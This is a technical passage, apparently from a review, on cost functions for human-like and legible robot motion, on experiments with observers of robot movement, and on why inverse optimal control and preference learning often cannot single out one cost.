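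| Penalised quantity, squared | Weight in Zhang and colleagues | Weight in the expert reward of Chen and colleagues | Nearest candidate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Torque |
| Joint acceleration | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Joint acceleration |
| Joint speed | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | none | Joint velocity |
| Change in commands | 0.01 | 0.01 | Torque change |

The last match is only approximate. In Zhang and colleagues' robot, a command is a target angle for a joint, and a controller produces a torque that depends on how far the joint is from its target. A sudden change in the command therefore causes a sudden change in torque.

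The weights look tiny because they multiply large quantities. If 20 joints each produce a torque of 30 newton-metres, the sum of squares is 18,000, and a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁶ makes the penalty 0.09 at each step. That is small beside the maximum reward of 3.0 for keeping to the commanded speed, but it can still determine which of two ways of walking earns more reward when both follow the command and the reference equally well.

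The whole training reward then has the form

r = task reward + learned naturalness − composite cost

Zhang and colleagues include the terms of the composite cost to prevent undesirable behaviour and keep the robot stable. Unlike movement scientists who use such costs, they do not claim that people minimise the same quantities. The penalties still influence which movement the robot learns, so if the people in the recordings moved more abruptly than the penalties favour, the robot will learn a compromise.

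Some of this influence comes before reinforcement learning begins. When Zhang and colleagues retarget a recording, they also penalise changes in joint speed from one frame to the next. The human reference motion may therefore already be smoother than the person's actual movement.

Learning from recordings does not require such penalties. The reward in *AMP*, which trained only simulated characters, combines a task term and a style term without a separate composite cost. The penalties alone were not enough for Zhang and colleagues, whose robot had a joint-angle FID of 2.74 without the generative prior and 0.93 with it. They did not test the prior without the penalties, so it is unclear how much the penalties contribute to the walk's natural appearance.

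More specific hand-written terms can do better. Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a humanoid to stand, walk and run without any motion capture. They rewarded features that biomechanics associates with efficient walking, such as a straight supporting knee and arms that swing in opposition to the legs. One of their terms is

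R = −L² − 0.4(L_left − L_right)²

L is the whole body's angular momentum about a vertical axis, which measures how strongly the body is twisting. The other two symbols are the arms' contributions. The first part encourages the arms to cancel the twist that the legs produce. The second encourages the arms to contribute equally, which they do when one swings forward as the other swings back. The reward also penalizes torque and arm energy, and a switch turns terms on or off depending on whether the robot is standing, walking or running.

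The resulting policy walked with straight knees and coordinated arm swing on a real Unitree G1, but the researchers tested running only in simulation. Training required no examples of people walking and no judgements about which walk looked better. However, the researchers had to know in advance which features make human walking efficient, and comparable knowledge is harder to find for a gesture or a zombie's shuffle.

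## The view that robot motion should be planned for the observer

Even when a robot moves just as a person would, the people beside it may not be able to tell what it is about to do. Some researchers therefore want robots to choose motions based on what an observer can infer from them. This view also uses a cost function, but the function describes what the observer expects of the robot, which may differ from what the robot itself minimises.

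Dragan and colleagues start from psychology's principle of rational action, which holds that people watching someone act assume the person is pursuing a goal efficiently. An observer who knows the goal therefore expects the most efficient path to it, and one who doesn't know the goal infers it by considering which goal would make the path so far efficient.

Bayes' rule shows why predictability and legibility can conflict:

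P(goal | path) = P(path | goal) P(goal) / Σ P(path | g) P(g)

The sum runs over all the goals g the observer considers. The most expected path maximises P(path | goal), and the most informative path maximises P(goal | path). A robot can make its goal more obvious by taking a path that is likely for that goal or unlikely for every other goal. In the earlier cup example, swinging out to the right makes the path a little less likely for the blue cup but much less likely for the red one, so the observer learns more.

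### The observer model

The model assumes that an observer who knows the goal G expects each path with a probability proportional to e^−C, as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q. The probability of each goal then follows in four steps:

1. Any complete path that begins this way costs C(S→Q), the cost so far, plus the cost of going on from Q to G.
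2. The robot could finish in many ways. The model keeps only the cheapest, whose cost is V_G(Q).
3. The model compares this with the cheapest path from the start to G, whose cost is V_G(S). Otherwise a nearby goal would seem likely merely because it is cheap to reach.
4. The result is multiplied by the prior P(G), which is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved.

Together these steps give

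P(G | S→Q) = P(G) exp[−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q) + V_G(S)] / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The exponent is minus the cost the robot would have wasted if it were heading for G. It is zero if the robot has so far taken the cheapest route to G, and negative if it has made a detour.

The cost so far is the same for every goal, so dividing by Z cancels it. The modelled observer therefore considers only the robot's current position, not how efficiently it got there.

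The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal G\* over the whole movement:

Legibility = ∫₀ᵀ P(G\* | S→x(t)) f(t) dt / ∫₀ᵀ f(t) dt

Here x(t) is the robot's position at time t and T is the duration of the motion. The weight f(t) makes early evidence count for more. One common choice is f(t) = T − t, which falls steadily to zero at t = T.

### Two paths to the same cup

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and heads for a cup at (3, 4), while another cup stands at (−3, 4). Each cup is 5 units from the start. The observer initially thinks either cup is equally likely to be the robot's goal, and judges a path's efficiency by its length.

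After 2.5 units on the straight path, the robot is at (1.5, 2), which is 2.5 units from the right-hand cup and 4.92 from the left-hand one. It has travelled no extra distance if its goal is the right-hand cup, and 2.5 + 4.92 − 5 = 2.42 extra units if its goal is the other. The probability that its goal is the right-hand cup is 1/(1 + e^−2.42), or 0.92. This is the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model.

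Now suppose the robot first moves sideways to (2.5, 0) and then turns towards the right-hand cup. At the turn it has also travelled 2.5 units, and it is 4.03 units from the right-hand cup and 6.80 from the left-hand one. The difference of 2.77 gives a probability of 0.94 for the right-hand cup. The whole trip is 6.53 units long, 31 per cent longer than the straight one.

| Distance travelled | Straight path | Sideways first | Straight path, cost × 0.2 | Sideways first, cost × 0.2 |
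|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The detour helps most at the beginning. After 4 units the straight path is slightly more informative, because the robot is closer to the cup. With f(t) = T − t and constant speed, the legibility score is about 0.77 for the straight path and 0.84 for the detour. The score includes no penalty for the longer trip.

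The last two columns are for an observer who expects efficiency less strictly, with every cost multiplied by 0.2. After 2.5 units the probabilities are lower, at 0.62 and 0.64. Both observers expect the same path if they know the goal, because multiplying every cost by a constant does not change which path is cheapest. Asking people which path they expect therefore cannot show how quickly they will become sure of a goal. The score depends on the cost the researcher assumes, including its scale.

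The example also shows a flaw in the model. If the robot kept going sideways to (10, 0), it would be 8.06 units from the right-hand cup, farther away than when it started, but the formula would still give that cup a probability of 0.996.

### Tests with people and a limit on exaggeration

In their original experiments, Dragan and colleagues showed people three characters, including a moving point and a robot with an arm. For these two, viewers found the goal easier to infer when the motion had a higher legibility score. The studies also suggested that observers differ in what they consider efficient for a robot.

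Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, produced such motion automatically. Their program starts with the most predictable path and changes it in small steps that each raise the legibility score. They used the squared speed, added up over the movement, as the observer's cost. They proved that, with two goals, the program can always raise the score by pushing the path farther from the wrong goal, so the path can become arbitrarily strange. They suspected that a real observer would eventually stop comparing the two goals and decide that the robot was broken or wanted something else.

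They therefore added a limit, called a trust region, which keeps the path's cost, by the observer's own standard, from exceeding β. To find a good value for β, they recruited 320 people online and kept usable data from 297. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video of a point moving towards one of two goals, and stopped it as soon as they felt confident which goal it was. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct answers scored more the earlier they came.

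The predictable path was the least legible. Scores rose with β and peaked at β = 40, so further exaggeration brought no benefit. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, scores did not fall significantly even at β = 320. One possible reason is that the measure may have missed confusion in the middle, since people who saw the most exaggerated path either guessed almost at once or waited until the end.

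Dragan and Srinivasa then showed 90 people the first half of a path and asked them to guess the goal, rate their confidence and rate how strongly they believed the point was going to neither goal. People were more confident and more often right at β = 40 than with either the predictable path or the most exaggerated one. They were also much more inclined to answer "neither" at β = 320. The limit works around the flaw in the observer model without correcting it, and the best value of β came from one simple scene.

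How much a robot needs to exaggerate its motion also depends on the scene. When the goals are closer together, the robot has to swing out more. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the predictable path, because swinging to either side would suggest the wrong goal. The method may also move the robot closer to an obstacle than people expect, to make clear which side the robot is aiming for.

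A bigger difficulty is that researchers know little about what people expect from a complicated robot. People expect a moving point to travel in a straight line. For an arm with seven joints, Dragan and Srinivasa again used squared speed, this time of the joints, and got sensible-looking motion, but they warned that this might not be the cost function people use. They suggested learning that function from the observer's demonstrations through inverse optimal control, or letting people get used to one way of moving. Learning from demonstrations would make legibility depend on the same inference that movement scientists have struggled with, and it assumes that people show a robot the motion they would expect from it.

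### Choosing how legible to be

Clearer motion takes more time and energy, and a robot does not always need it. Recent methods therefore let an engineer or a program choose how clear the motion should be. These methods use diffusion models, which generate output by removing noise, like the model tuned with MotionCritic.

Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model on many curved paths, each labelled from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible), with 0 for predictable motion. An engineer sets the label, the model generates a matching path, and a second model turns the path into robot commands. In simulated reaching, the paths changed smoothly from ambiguous to legible as the label rose. At the most legible setting, they scored about as well as paths from Legibility Diffuser, an earlier method that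 always aims for maximum legibility.

The labels come from a simpler observer model, which ignores the cost of getting to a goal and assumes that a robot's position follows a bell curve around its goal, so only the distances to the goals matter. In the two-cup example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 units would give the right-hand cup a probability of 0.73 after 2.5 units on the straight path and 0.84 after the sideways move. The path-length model gives almost the same probability at both points. The bell curve would therefore give an engineer far more reason to make the detour, though neither calculation shows what a person would think.

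In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026), the robot switches between legible and efficient motion by itself. A program draws an ellipse around the region between the robot and its goal. If another possible goal lies inside it, the robot moves legibly, and otherwise it moves efficiently. The researchers left the original diffusion model unchanged and trained two small add-on networks, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and one on the most efficient fifth.

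In simulated reaching for one of two blocks, they compared how far each method kept from the wrong block and how short its path was, with both measures scaled so that higher is better:

| Method | Distance from wrong block, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
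| Switching method | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

In ambiguous scenes, the switching method produced a much shorter path that was somewhat less clear. It was the most efficient method when the scene was clear, and it also ran on a real arm. However, neither this team nor Shi and colleagues asked people to infer a goal from the motion, so their results show that the methods can raise a chosen score but don't establish that observers understand the robot sooner.

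Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did test people in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, where the robot has no goal of its own. A person steers a robot arm with a game controller, while a program estimates which object the person wants and helps the arm reach it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the person cannot tell whether the program has guessed correctly. The researchers therefore made the arm favour movements that would be likely if the person wanted the guessed object and unlikely if they wanted the other.

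In a simulation with 20 people, the program paused each attempt halfway and asked participants which object it had guessed. They answered correctly 54 per cent of the time with ordinary help, barely better than chance, compared with 96 per cent at medium legibility and 99 per cent at high legibility. They found high legibility the most intuitive but rated collaboration no better than at the medium setting (6.95 and 7.00 out of 10), and some complained that the robot was too assertive. Like the trust region, these results count against simply maximising legibility.

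Fifteen other people used a real robot arm. Legible help reduced their input by 27 per cent but lengthened the task by 12 per cent, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. The researchers did not test what happens when the program is confident and wrong. Legible motion might then help the person notice the mistake, but the program also takes more control as its confidence rises, which would make the mistake harder to correct.

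### Legible motion and people's corrections

If people infer a robot's goal sooner, they should be able to correct its mistakes sooner. This matters for learned rewards because a robot can treat a correction as evidence of what a person wants. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with 60 people. Each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes in holes and could push the arm whenever it seemed to be going wrong. The arm moved legibly, predictably or illegibly. In the illegible condition, it first headed towards a hole it was not going to use. The arm was either competent, with 75 per cent of its planned movements correct, or incompetent, with 25 per cent correct. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them, but its movements were fixed in advance.

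Wang and colleagues found no evidence that legible motion made people's corrections earlier or more accurate. With a competent robot, people stepped in after 13.6 seconds on average when it moved legibly and 13.5 seconds when it moved predictably. The robot's competence had a larger effect, opposite to the one the researchers had predicted. People corrected a competent robot earlier, and made unnecessary corrections in 10 per cent of its correct movements, compared with 2 per cent for an incompetent robot. They failed to correct 11 per cent of the incompetent robot's mistakes and 3 per cent of the competent robot's. The researchers suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

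The timing may explain why legibility made no difference. When people intervened in legible or predictable movements, the arm had already covered at least 84 per cent of its path on average. Legible motion helps most at the beginning, and by this stage any path would have shown where the arm was going. Half of the planned mistakes also missed the holes altogether, a possibility that an observer trying to work out which hole the robot is aiming for may not consider. The study also had only ten people in each of its six groups, so it could have missed a modest effect.

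Legibility affected only the link between how hard people pushed the robot and how precisely they corrected it. People who pushed harder generally made more precise corrections, but among those supervising an incompetent robot, this link was weaker when the robot moved legibly than when it moved predictably. A program that treats a hard push as a sign of a precise correction would therefore be less reliable when an incompetent robot moves legibly. The researchers treated each correction as independent, although many came from the same person, so their statistics may overstate how certain this difference is.

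Corrections can serve as preference data. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people to learn how they valued a robot's behaviour. Each correction supplies a pair of paths to compare, and the person presumably prefers the new path to the one the robot had planned. The moments before a correction supply more pairs, assuming the robot's behaviour was getting worse until the person stepped in. Pairs from after the intervention were especially good for inferring the person's goal, and pairs from before it were good for predicting when people would step in. Combining them worked well for both, even for people whose data the program had not seen.

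The earlier experiment suggests a risk in learning a reward from when people step in. They reacted sooner to the same kind of mistake if the robot was usually right, so the reward could reflect the robot's record as well as the quality of the movement.

### Which intention to show in a hallway

In most studies of legibility, the observer sits still while a robot reaches for an object. A pedestrian meeting a robot in a hallway is also moving, and mainly needs to know which side the robot will take. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, asked which intention the robot should make clear.

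Forty-five people, mostly young and recruited through a university, walked back and forth along a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long, putting stickers on a board at each end. A wheeled robot travelled the other way at up to 0.33 m/s, so they met head-on at every crossing. Each person made six crossings with each of five strategies, in varying order:

- Destination: the robot makes clear which end of the hallway it is heading for.
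- Fixed side: the robot signals that it will pass on the left or right, chosen at random beforehand.
- Adaptive side: the robot predicts which side the person will take and signals the other.
- Social momentum: the robot reinforces whichever passing side is emerging from how the two are moving around each other.
- No signal: the robot only tries to reach its end efficiently and safely.

People rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort from 1 to 9. In a later, exploratory analysis, the researchers calculated how early each encounter was settled. At each moment, they calculated how close the person and robot would come if neither changed speed or direction, and they counted the encounter as settled once that distance stayed above 0.8 m.

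| Strategy | Competence | Discomfort | Settled before closest approach (s) | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Participants rated the two strategies that adapted to them as significantly more competent than the other three. Participants also walked more smoothly, with less acceleration, when the robot signalled a side by any method than when it signalled its destination or nothing. Signalling the destination was no better than not signalling, and participants complained that the robot ignored where they were.

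That result counts less against the original theory than it seems to. The efficient path to one end of a hallway cannot be mistaken for a path to the other, so the most legible path is also the most predictable one. The robot also always went to the opposite end, so people had nothing to learn from the signal. In the observer model, the researcher must list the possible goals before calculating any probabilities, and here a list of destinations left out what the pedestrian needed to know.

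It is harder to tell whether people benefited because they understood the robot or because it got out of their way. The calculated distance grows when the robot moves aside, even if the person has inferred nothing. When asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, people gave similar answers for all five strategies, though that wording fits the robot's destination better than the side on which it would pass.

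The fixed-side strategy provides the best evidence for signalling itself, because the robot chose its side without regard to the person. Encounters were still settled earlier than with no signal, and people walked more smoothly. The robot was not simply following a local custom, since only about half of the fixed-side encounters ended with the two passing on the customary side, compared with 76 per cent with no signal and 69 per cent overall. The adaptive strategies combine clear signalling with giving way, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Goyal and colleagues also tuned each strategy separately, so some of the differences could come from the tuning.

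### Distracted pedestrians

Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the observer's cost by a number λ. Multiplying the cost by 0.2 in the two-cup example is the same as setting λ to 5. As λ grows, all goals become equally likely, and the observer can't learn anything from the robot's motion.

The researchers recruited another 45 people to test whether legible motion still helps people who are not paying attention. The participants listened to a spoken passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone while they walked. They met robots using social momentum, the adaptive side or no signal, and the researchers compared them with the undistracted people from the first study. The task did distract them, since they reported about twice the mental demand and walked at 0.96 m/s instead of 1.11 m/s.

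Distracted people rated the three robots similarly but moved differently around them. Their acceleration was significantly lower with social momentum than with no signal. It was also lower with the adaptive side, but not significantly. Encounters were settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with social momentum, 1.78 seconds before with the adaptive side and 0.81 seconds before with no signal.

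The researchers had expected legible motion to matter more to distracted people, but found no evidence that it did. They suggest that people may respond to a robot's movement at the edge of their attention without forming an opinion about it. Alternatively, the robot may have done more of the avoiding, which would help a pedestrian who had noticed nothing. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the researchers did not measure what people inferred or estimate λ. The robot was also slow enough that people could probably look at their phones without much risk.

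A reward learned from people's ratings can miss differences that show up in their movement. Training a program on the distracted participants' opinions would have given it little basis for preferring one robot to another, whereas training it on how those participants walked would have led it to favour social momentum.

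## Does the evidence single out one cost?

The evidence does not yet single out one cost. Experiments have ruled out several simple costs, such as minimum jerk as a general law of arm movement, but they have usually left more than one candidate. Sometimes the remaining candidates are mathematically equivalent, so no recording of the task could distinguish them. More often their predictions differ, but only slightly for the movements people made in the experiments.

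### A cost term that no movement reveals

A mass of 1 kg slides on a frictionless rail. It is at distance x from its target, has velocity v, and a controller pushes it with force u. The controller minimises

C = ∫₀^∞ (4x² + 5v² + 2cxv + u²) dt

where c is any number between about −4.47 and 4.47, the range in which the terms in x and v cannot add up to something negative. When c is positive, the term 2cxv penalises moving away from the target and gives credit for moving towards it. One might expect a controller with a large c to hurry.

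It does not. Since v is the rate of change of x, and u is the rate of change of v, multiplying out (u + 2x + 3v)² and collecting terms gives, for any motion that starts at x₀ with velocity v₀ and comes to rest at the target,

C = ∫₀^∞ (u + 2x + 3v)² dt + (6 − c)x₀² + 4x₀v₀ + 3v₀²

Only the integral depends on the control u, and it is zero when u = −2x − 3v. The best feedback gains are therefore 2 on position and 3 on velocity for every admissible c. The number c appears only in a term set by the starting point, because 2xv is the rate of change of x², so every motion from x₀ to the target receives the same total credit for approaching.

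Suppose the mass starts at rest 1 m from the target. A second controller uses gains of 1 and 2.

| Gains | Cost at c = −4 | Cost at c = 0 | Cost at c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

The totals vary greatly with c, but the second controller is always worse by 0.5. Watching an imperfect controller would not help identify c either. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a movement's probability depends on how its cost compares with the costs of the alternatives, and c shifts all of these costs equally.

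Rouot and Lasserre (2017) give the general form in *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization*. If g is any smooth function of the body's state that is zero at the target, subtracting its rate of change from the cost at each instant leaves the best movement unchanged. This is because the subtraction adds the same amount, the value of g at the start, to the total cost of every movement from that start to the target. There are infinitely many such functions, and Rouot and Lasserre compare finding a physically meaningful cost among the results to looking for a needle in a haystack.

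Reinforcement learning has the same result under the name of potential shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that an engineer can add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for going from state s to state s′ without changing which policies are optimal. Here Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Engineers use this deliberately, to reward progress and speed up training. With γ = 1 and Φ = −cx², the extra reward in the rail example is the term 2cxv with its sign reversed.

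### What a feedback rule does determine

In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem for systems with linear mechanics and a quadratic cost, like the mass on the rail. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (Li, Yao and Hu, 2018) describes the problem as finding whether any cost makes an observed feedback rule optimal and, if so, which costs do.

In the rail example, a recording can rule out the whole family of costs even though it does nothing to narrow down c. If the weight on u² is 1 and the observed gains are k₁ on position and k₂ on velocity, the weight on x² must be k₁² and the weight on v² must be k₂² − 2k₁. Gains of 2 and 3 give the original weights of 4 and 5. Gains of 2 and 1 would require a weight of −3 on v², which is not allowed, so no cost in the family makes that controller optimal. If a mass released from rest overshoots its target by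 more than about 4 per cent of the starting distance, its controller is not optimal for any of these costs.

The data determined only two numbers, and the weights 4, 5 and 1 follow from them only when the term 2cxv is left out. A researcher who had never considered that term would find exactly this one set of weights and might conclude that the data alone had determined it.

More of the cost stays undetermined when a body has more joints. Near a fixed posture, an arm with two joints has four state variables (two angles and two speeds) and two torques, so a steady feedback rule for it contains 8 numbers. A general quadratic cost contains 10 numbers for the state and 3 for the torques, or 12 in total after fixing the overall scale. Knowing the feedback rule therefore typically leaves at least four of those 12 undetermined.

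Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, proved exactly when this happens for a task that continues indefinitely in discrete time steps. They assume that the weight on effort is already known. Let A describe how the state changes by itself and B how a command changes it, let Q contain the weights on the state, and let P give the lowest future cost from each state. The true Q is not identifiable if and only if there are nonzero changes ΔP and ΔQ with

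- BᵀΔP = 0
- ΔQ = ΔP − AᵀΔPA

that keep P + ΔP and Q + ΔQ from assigning negative costs. The first line says that the alteration to future cost is one that the next command cannot influence.

In their example, a mover at position x with speed v moves next to x + v. The true cost penalises only squared position and effort. Adding α(v² + 2xv) to it, for a small positive α, leaves the behaviour unchanged. The expression v² + 2xv equals (x + v)² − x², the change in squared position over one step, and these changes cancel when summed. The rail example works the same way, but here the extra term includes a penalty on speed. A researcher could therefore report that the mover dislikes speed even though it cares only about distance and effort.

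A deadline can make these costs distinguishable. If pushing must stop at time T, wherever the mass is, the integral of 2xv is x(T)² − x₀², and the controller can influence x(T). A tenth of a second before the end, the best gain on position is about 0.4 for c = 4, almost zero for c = 0 and about −0.4 for c = −4. In *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, Yu and Ni (2026) use such changes in gain over time to prove that recordings can determine both the cost and the mechanics of the system if the starting states and the gains vary enough. They also give three computable indices of how informative the data are, and their error bounds grow rapidly as any index approaches zero.

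The proof also assumes that the penalty on the final state is a known multiple of the penalty during the movement. Without an assumption like this, the ambiguity returns, because a controller with c = 4 and no separate final penalty behaves exactly like one with c = 0 and a final penalty of 4x(T)². A person reaching for a cup has to finish at the cup, so the final position of a reach gives no information about c.

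### When additive costs are unique

The evidence is more likely to single out one cost if each part of the cost depends on a single variable, but different costs can still predict the same behavior. Suppose three fingers press side by side, 1 cm apart, with a total force of 12 newtons. Each finger presses with 4 newtons whether the person minimises the sum of the squared forces or the sum of their fourth powers. Changing the total to 9 or 15 newtons does not help distinguish the two costs, because both always predict equal shares.

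Now require a turning effect as well, so that the right finger must press 6 newtons harder than the left.

| Task | Squared forces | Fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 12 N | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Total of 12 N, right minus left 6 N | 1, 4, 7 | 0.4, 5.1, 6.4 |

A uniqueness theorem from 2010, which grew out of research on how fingers share force, generalises this. It requires the cost to be a sum of smooth functions of one variable each, and the task to impose at least two linear requirements that the researcher can vary independently. The problem must also not split into separate parts. If the left and right hands had unrelated tasks, the person would never shift force between them, so the data would not show how the person weighs one hand against the other. Under these conditions, the functions are unique apart from a common scale and linear terms that don't affect the choice. Later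 simulations showed that researchers can infer the wrong cost when the conditions are violated.

The theorem is encouraging for pressing and gripping, but it does not cover the composite costs proposed for reaching. Those costs are not sums of one-variable functions, because the torque at the shoulder depends on the elbow's position and motion, and energy depends on torque and speed together.

Ajami, Gauthier and colleagues (2012), in *How Humans Fly*, obtained a similar result for movement along a path. They wanted drones to choose routes at least as well as a human pilot, and assumed that the pilot minimises the integral of some unknown function L of the control. For a broad class of systems, three recorded paths that share a value of the control are in general enough to reconstruct L, but two are not. For a drone at constant speed, where the control is the rate of turning, two paths are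 enough. Even then, L is known only up to a linear term, but this term doesn't affect which path is optimal, because its integral is proportional to the total change of heading, which the endpoints fix.

Three is surprisingly few, given that L can have almost any convex shape. But the result assumes perfect recordings of optimal paths and a cost that depends only on the control.

### Weights the data barely constrain

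Candidate costs can also be different in principle and almost indistinguishable in practice. Apart from any constraints, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions require the weighted slopes of the candidates to cancel. Suppose that a movement can vary in only two ways, and that the slopes of three candidates at the recorded movement are:

| Way of varying the movement | Jerk | Torque change | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
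| First | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Second | 1 | 1.01 | −1 |

The slopes cancel if jerk and energy have equal weights and torque change has none. If the last entry were −1.01 instead of −1, the slopes would cancel with equal weights on torque change and energy and none on jerk. A 1 per cent error in one slope can therefore make a person who minimises jerk and energy appear to minimise torque change and energy.

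In *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (2022), Colombel, Daney and Charpillet propose checking this with singular value decomposition, which splits the possible weights into independent directions and measures how badly each one violates the optimality conditions. A value of zero means the weights satisfy the conditions exactly. In the table above, the three values are about 3.9, 0.007 and 0. The zero corresponds to the solution, but 0.007 is so close to zero that the data hardly constrain the trade-off between jerk and torque change. If only one value were near zero, the weights would be trustworthy, at least for that list of candidates.

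When the data constrain the weights only loosely, the inferred weights also depend on the method. *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* (Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes the movements that satisfy the optimality conditions for some set of weights as a smooth surface, with one dimension fewer than the number of candidate costs. Each method of inverse optimal control projects the recording onto that surface differently. The projections agree when the recording lies exactly on the surface, but real recordings never do. Two laboratories using different methods could therefore infer different weights from the same reach and the same candidate costs.

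In *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021), Rebula, Schaal and colleagues tested how far such ambiguity misleads an analysis when the correct answer is known. They simulated a walker with a torso and two jointed legs that minimised a weighted mix of hip torque, knee torque and torque change, then tried to recover the weights from a single step. With the correct model and candidate costs, the average error in the weights was below 1 per cent. They then added three candidates that were not part of what the walker minimised: torso angle, foot height and deviation from a set step length.

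When the true weights were equal, the procedure gave substantial weight to these distractors. It had tried weights close to the true ones but rejected them because the wrong ones reproduced the step slightly better. In the other cases, where one true cost dominated, it still identified that cost. Adding noise to the recorded step produced the worst match to the movement but the smallest weight error of any imperfect condition. A close match between computed and recorded movement is therefore poor evidence that the weights are right.

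Rebula and colleagues expect jerk and torque change to be particularly hard to tell apart because they are roughly proportional to each other. They also point out that an unmodelled constraint can be mistaken for a preference. If a walker has to lift the feet over a mat that the model leaves out, researchers may conclude that the walker prefers to lift the feet.

### Could any mix produce the data?

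Before looking for the right weights, a researcher can check whether any weighting of the candidate costs makes the recorded movement optimal. For convex costs, which have no separate local minima, Bečanović and colleagues turn this check into a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. If no weighting makes the recording exactly optimal, their distance test measures how far off the candidate costs are.

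In the earlier example of touching a pole, one candidate cost was lowest for a touch at a mark, and the other for a touch 10 cm above it. Weighted mixtures of the two can produce any touch between those heights, but only those. If a person touches the pole 14 cm above the mark, even the best choice of weights predicts a touch 4 cm too low.

Bečanović and colleagues tested their lower bound on this distance with five candidates and 100 noisy copies of a point that no mix of them could produce. The average distance was 4.09 and the lower bound averaged 3.78, high enough to reject the candidates with confidence. Choosing weights by minimising the violation of the optimality conditions gave predictions that were 6.98 away on average. These were toy problems in two and three dimensions. The lower bound is derived for quadratic costs and linear constraints, so it does not yet apply to a moving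 arm. Rouot and Lasserre's method gives a rougher warning. If the recorded movements stay far from optimal under the best cost it can find, the list of candidates is probably too short.

A longer list of candidate costs makes the test easier to pass but can leave the weights undetermined. Suppose someone touches the pole 4 cm above the mark. With two candidates, the weights must be 0.6 and 0.4. If we add a third candidate that is lowest for a touch at 5 cm, weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 still predict 4 cm, but so do 0.2, 0 and 0.8, and everything in between. A longer list is more likely to include the true cost, but the data may not be enough to identify it. No statistical method removes this trade-off, though reporting the number of candidates beside the fit would make it visible.

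### The same ambiguity in preferences

The same problem arises when the data are people's comparisons of robot clips. Suppose that viewers care about jerk and effort, and that effort is twice the jerk in every clip they see. This is plausible, since a clumsy controller probably wastes effort and shakes at the same time. With a weight of 3 on jerk and 0 on effort, a clip's total cost is three times its jerk. With a weight of 1 on each, the total is its jerk plus twice its jerk, which is the same. Both weightings predict identical choices for every pair of clips, and so does any other weight a on jerk and b on effort with a + 2b = 3.

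Then two new clips break the pattern. Clip A has jerk 2 and effort 4, and clip B has jerk 1 and effort 7. The Bradley-Terry model gives:

| Weights (jerk, effort) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Chance that people prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6 | 3 | 95% |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 8 | 12% |

More comparisons of the old kind would not show which row is right. The weights are identifiable only if the differences between clips vary in as many independent directions as there are weights. The ambiguity is worse for a neural network, which has no explicit weights for jerk and effort. Any function that agrees with the data where effort is twice the jerk will fit, whatever its values elsewhere.

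If effort departs only slightly from twice the jerk, telling the two sets of weights apart takes many pairs. With a departure of 0.1 in a typical pair, switching from one set to the other changes a 50 per cent chance to about 52.5 per cent, so telling them apart would take roughly 1,600 evenly matched pairs. With a departure of 1, it would take about 16.

How researchers cut the clips also affects what preferences can reveal. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every instant doesn't change the preferences. If all clips show whole movements from the same start to the same goal, preferences can't reveal a potential-shaping term such as 2cxv, and neither can recordings. Short clips with different starts and ends can reveal it, because the term adds more reward to clips that show more progress. In this respect, preferences are potentially more informative than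 demonstrations.

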